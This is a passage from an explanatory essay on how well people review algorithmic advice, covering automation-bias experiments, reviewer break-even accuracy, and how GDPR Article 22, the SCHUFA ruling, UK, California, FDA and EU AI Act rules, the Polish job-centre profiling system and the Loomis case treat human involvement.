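A system can criticise the person's own decision instead of recommending one. The handler would write "refuse, because the policy excludes skiing", and the system might point out that the accident happened in the hotel. She would stay in practice and receive only objections. The second opinions in the Everett trial are the nearest test of this, and they improved diagnosis about as clearly as first opinions did. However, a second opinion usually includes a recommendation, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of criticism.

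A critic also invites errors of omission. If it usually finds mistakes, the handler may stop looking for them and treat its silence as approval. It can also talk her out of a sound decision, and a fluent system would have many chances to do so if asked to criticize every decision.

Employers can also plant wrong recommendations to see whether reviewers notice, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If reviewers learn how they did, the planted errors can train them to pay attention. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people solved puzzles with the assistant. Some earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% versus 87.6%.

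This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, because people became better at telling good advice from bad instead of just more suspicious. Even so, they followed most of the wrong answers. People given money and feedback were right 64.2% of the time on a puzzle without the assistant, but only 45.5% with a faulty assistant. The experiment combined money with feedback, so we can't tell which of them worked. Most workplaces also can't tell reviewers right away whether they were right. Employers can do so in a few cases by planting errors, because they then know the answer.

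Planted errors take effort to use well. An employer has to write plausible errors, replace them as staff learn to recognise them, and, when a reviewer accepts one, cancel it before it takes effect. A small number of planted errors also gives only a rough estimate of how many one person catches. If the handler catches 10 of 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. At one planted error per 100 claims, she would have to review 5,000 claims to see 50.

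A handler's override rate is easier to collect, but like the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, it doesn't show whether she rejected the right ones. Making the rate a target would be worse. If the insurer demanded 5% and the handler met it by overriding 50 claims at random, she would correct about five errors and overturn about 45 right answers, leaving 860 right outcomes out of 1,000.

### Reviewing an adviser that is usually better

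We can use the experiments above to estimate how accurate an adviser can become before case-by-case review does more harm than good. The break-even accuracy is *w*/(*w* + *r*).

| Reviewers | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler (invented) | 20% | 3% | 87% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 73% |
| Shaw and Nave, money and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 84% |
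| Chanda and colleagues | 33.7% | 10.4% | 76% |

The rows from Shaw and Nave overstate how well reviewers did, because everyone who rejected a wrong answer is counted as having then found the right one. The tasks also differ, so the table is only a rough guide. But an adviser that is right more than nine times in ten would exceed every group's break-even point. Asking a person to reconsider each of its answers would probably lower accuracy, even with the best of these remedies.

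Review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy, because some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose the handler's 20 corrections each save a traveller from wrongly losing £1,000, while her 27 mistakes each pay out £200 that the insurer didn't owe. Her review prevents £20,000 of wrongful losses and costs £5,400, although it reduces the number of right decisions. Someone has to decide how to weigh these errors, because the right weighting can't be read off the system's record.

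A reviewer can also add facts that the system never received. The handler might learn by telephone that a traveller's documents burned in a hotel fire. She can correct the system's information well even if the system weighs evidence better than she does. An insurer could ask her to override the system only when she can name such a fact or a rule that the system misapplied. This would prevent many mistaken overrides, but also some good corrections that experienced people make before they can say what is wrong.

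Review can also alert a manager when the system gets worse. Suppose an update reduces its accuracy to 600 of 1,000 claims. If the handler's override rates stay the same, she corrects 80 errors and spoils 18 right answers, raising the total to 662. Her overrides also rise from 47 per 1,000 to 98. A manager who sees them double has good reason to stop the system and investigate, even without knowing which overrides were right. In normal weeks, her review results in seven fewer right outcomes per 1,000, a modest loss that is worth accepting for the warning if such failures are likely enough.

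The alarm works only while she can still recognise a bad recommendation. The insurer could protect that ability by giving her 50 of every 1,000 claims without any advice. If she is right about 80% of them and the system would have been right about 90%, she will get about five more wrong than the system would have. The insurer can also use these claims to measure how well people do unaided, and a later audit can reveal kinds of claim where the handler is still the better judge. The insurer could then have her decide those kinds of claim herself, and check the system's work on the rest by auditing samples.

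## When rules and courts treat advice as a decision

A court may find that a system decided an insurance claim even though an employee approved its recommendation. This matters to the customer because some legal protections apply only when a machine has made the decision. They can include an explanation, a review by a person and, in the European Union, a ban on making the decision that way. The test under some laws is how closely the outcomes follow the system's output, while under others it is what the human reviewer did or could have done.

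### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" seems to exclude every advisory system, since a person makes the final decision. On that reading, a company could avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommended.

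The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. It is usually called SCHUFA, after the German company whose credit scores it concerned. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and supplies the scores to lenders. After SCHUFA sent one lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong.

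SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It defended itself, in effect, as an adviser, saying that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed, and the German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

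Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a significant effect. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that nobody disputed that Article 22 can cover a refusal of credit or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The difficult question was whether a score sent to somebody else is a decision. The CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court concluded that producing a score is already a decision about the applicant when the score plays such a "determining role".

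The ruling puts the duty to explain the credit score on SCHUFA, which knows how the score was calculated. If the court had found that only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score. The bank might have had to, but it generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated it. Nobody would then have been both able and required to tell the applicant why she was refused.

It also makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies. A company may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so companies must comply even if nobody complains.

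The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, and Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, asks what the phrase means in practice. The ruling classified SCHUFA's score as an automated decision but left open whether a bank employee who follows the score makes one too. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* emphasises that Article 22 applied to the scores despite human involvement, because the banks followed them for almost all credit decisions.

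The law is less clear when a lender calculates the score itself. No outside agency then withholds the explanation, but the lender could still refuse to explain the score if an employee's signature is enough to make the decision human. The CJEU's concern about people circumventing Article 22 supports applying the same reasoning within one company, although the facts of the case did not require the court to go that far.

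### What an explanation must contain

SCHUFA settled who may owe an explanation, and a case decided in February 2025 addressed what it must include. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit decisions* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, and another court then had to work out what Dun & Bradstreet must do to comply.

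The CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it. One useful explanation shows how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one.

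With that explanation, she can correct a wrong address or argue that a recent move is weak evidence of whether she will pay a phone bill. She can't use it to check whether the score predicts well, which would require data on many customers. The explanation may also be hard to produce for a neural network, where the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. But the ruling makes it riskier for companies to use a scoring method they can't explain.

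If Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Mondaq expects this procedure to raise further questions, including when and how companies should consult the authority.

### Other places to draw the line

The United Kingdom kept the word "solely" after it left the EU, but has now defined it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A person's signature alone therefore doesn't stop a decision from counting as solely automated. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act also made solely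 automated decisions easier to justify, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The phrase sounds as if it would include a very influential adviser, but the regulations define it as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

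- know how to interpret and use the output
- review the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to change the decision.

An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that part. The final rules therefore don't cover a score that an attentive employee nearly always follows, though the draft would have.

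California has also considered a graded test for employers. A 2025 bill, SB 7, would have barred them from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer who relied "primarily" on the system would have needed a person to review its output and gather other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the state passed a law on firing decisions in September 2026.

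The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related question when it decides which medical software to regulate as a device. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises clinicians is exempt if it meets several conditions. One is that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. A program that ranks blood-pressure drugs might qualify if it shows the patient data, guidelines and reasoning behind the ranking. A program that analyses mammograms doesn't qualify, however well its output is explained, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

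The FDA's test depends on what a clinician could do with the software, so a hospital where doctors accept every recommendation unread could still be using exempt software. In 2022, the FDA recognised part of this problem in guidance that warned about automation bias, especially in emergencies, when clinicians have no time to review anything. In January 2026, it relaxed the guidance for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate. The experiments described earlier suggest that the FDA's test protects patients less than it seems to, because explanations and sources can make wrong advice more convincing.

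| Rule | What it tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Whether the outcome draws strongly on an automated score | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Test in force since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Whether a person understood the output, reviewed it with other relevant information and could change the decision | In force, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 for companies already using such technology |
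| US exemption for clinical software | Whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the advice | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Whether the system's intended use is high-risk | In force, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 |

### The EU rules still to come

Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. According to Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, restored the "right not to be subject" wording in a May draft. He reads this as keeping the prohibition in principle that the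 CJEU had found in Article 22.

Another dispute concerns when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. If it is necessary only when no human could make the decision, lenders can almost never use this exception, since bank staff judged loan applications long before banks had computers. The Commission wanted the law to state that a decision can qualify even if a human could also make it. In its May draft, the Council of the EU (2026) moved this point to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but isn't binding. It added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

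The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before the final negotiations could begin. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

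Most duties under the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for. The Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. A system intended for one of these uses needs risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight, among other things, even if it only gives advice.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A program that sorts loan applications by language could qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a credit-scoring system can't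 be exempted as preparatory. The CJEU had similarly refused to treat SCHUFA's score as only a preparatory act.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. A separate rule requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

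These duties were due to apply to listed uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Barczentewicz reports that the new date for listed uses, such as credit scoring, is 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. A European bank can therefore use a credit score throughout 2026 without meeting Article 14, although it must still comply with the GDPR.

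### A lender that follows its score 97% of the time

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. An outside agency's score recommends approving 800 and refusing 200, and the lender's staff follow the recommendation in 970 cases. That 97% rate doesn't establish that SCHUFA applies, even though it is close to "almost all". The finding in that case was about how often a low score led to a refusal, which can't be calculated from the overall rate.

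If all 30 departures were loans to people with low scores, the staff refused 170 of the 200 low scorers, or 85%. If all 30 were refusals of people with high scores, the staff refused every low scorer. The lender follows the score equally often in both cases, but an applicant with a low score has a chance of getting a loan only in the first. A court applying SCHUFA should therefore ask for the refusal rate among people with low scores. The score is clearly a decision under Article 22 if that rate is 100%, but at 85% the agency could argue that it isn't, though a court might still find that the lender draws strongly on it.

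The UK test depends on how the staff reached those 970 decisions. Suppose employees at one branch read each applicant's bank statements, sometimes phone the applicant, and usually agree with the score. Employees at another branch glance at the score and click to accept it. Both branches could follow the score 97% of the time, but only the first has a good claim to meaningful human involvement. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how long employees spend on each file, what information they can see, and whether managers discourage them from departing from the score.

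California's test would also treat the branches differently, because the employees who only click don't review other relevant information. But much of a lender's data falls outside California's privacy law because a federal financial privacy law already covers it. The FDA's test doesn't apply to loans, but a similar rule for lenders would depend on whether employees could see and evaluate the reasons for a score, regardless of the 97% figure.

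Under the AI Act, the score is high-risk in both branches, and would be even if the staff rejected half of its recommendations. This makes the Act easier to apply, since nobody has to estimate the score's influence. It also prevents the lender from avoiding the Act's duties by adding an employee who approves recommendations without reviewing them. But meeting those duties wouldn't exempt the score from Article 22, so from December 2027 the agency may have to comply with both the Act and Article 22.

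The override rate does set an upper limit on how many of the score's mistakes the lender's staff corrected. They changed 30 outcomes, so if the score was wrong about 100 applicants, at least 70 of those errors remained.

### Polish job centres and a Wisconsin sentence

Poland used a scoring system whose override rate is known. From 2014, its public job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. An employee interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions, and software calculated the profile. People in the third profile, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, had access to few of the usual programmes. The employee could change the profile.

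According to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, employees overrode the program's profile in 0.58% of cases, or about six in every 1,000. If the program had been wrong about 50 of those 1,000 people, at least 44 would have kept the wrong profile. The report's explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the program was objective. Some employees also influenced the profile earlier by how they asked the questions or recorded the answers, so the override rate understates their influence.

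A legal defect, rather than the low rate, ended the system. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had used a ministerial regulation to specify which data it collected for profiling, when the constitution required a statute. The government abolished the profiles in 2019. The case shows a limit of tests based on who made the decision, because even an employee who carefully reviewed every profile could not have fixed that defect.

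Courts have also allowed judges to use scores as long as the judge still makes the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A commercial program called COMPAS had rated him a high risk for reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the rating when he refused probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

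The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. Judges can't use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also include a warning that its calculation is secret, that it describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

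In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That may be true, but his saying so is weak evidence that the score had no effect. Most participants in the ChatGPT trolley experiment said much the same about their own judgements, even though the advice had shifted them. A judge who has already reached a conclusion can also easily find independent reasons for it, because most criminal records contain something that supports a longer sentence. A stricter rule would require the judge to write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, so that an appeal court could see whether the score had changed it.

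Loomis received less information than EU law would have given the phone customer in Austria. The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that he could check the answers and public records that went into his score. This let him correct a wrong fact, but he couldn't find out how much that fact had affected the score.

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and others required that officials' involvement be meaningful. He argued that all three approaches depend on people telling an algorithm's good advice from its bad, which research shows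 they do poorly.

Green's second argument is that these policies can make matters worse. If a government may use a doubtful algorithm as long as an official reviews its output, the official's presence becomes a reason to adopt it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official for failing to step in. *Loomis* fits this description. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed judges to keep using it, reasoning that they could take those doubts into account, without requiring anyone to show that they could.

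He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, by showing that it suits the decision and producing evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. For the Polish system, the labour ministry would have had to test whether job-centre staff noticed wrong profiles before making staff responsible for correcting them.

One reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe other roles, such as giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity and taking responsibility. Someone who is refused a loan may want to explain a gap in her employment to a person who can respond, even if this seldom changes the result. These roles are a good reason to keep people involved, but they don't answer Green's argument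 about policies that promise to catch mistakes. The three scholars want lawmakers to state which role a person is meant to perform and to provide what that role requires.

Johann Laux offers another reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Laux accepts that individual reviewers are unreliable and suggests designing better institutions around them, with measures such as limiting how long overseers serve, having several people decide together and making them justify their decisions. This is compatible with much of Green's proposal, since both would stop assuming that oversight works. But Laux emphasizes finding ways to make oversight under the AI Act effective, whereas Green emphasizes requiring agencies to prove that it is effective before they use the algorithm.

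The AI Act also addresses part of the criticism, because human oversight is only one of its requirements. The system must also meet standards for accuracy and data, so a provider can't excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to the employee who reviews it. But Article 14 doesn't require the evidence that Green asks for. A bank could train its staff about automation bias and give them an override button without ever testing whether they notice a wrong score.

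A drawback of Green's proposal is that an agency keeps its existing process while it gathers evidence, and that process may be worse than the algorithm. Employees at the Polish job centres also made mistakes before 2014, and nobody had required proof that their unaided judgement was accurate. A fair test would compare the old process, the algorithm alone and the algorithm with a reviewer on the same cases and by the same standard. If the reviewer made the results worse, the agency would have to find another way to hear people's objections, such as an appeal to someone who hasn't seen the score.
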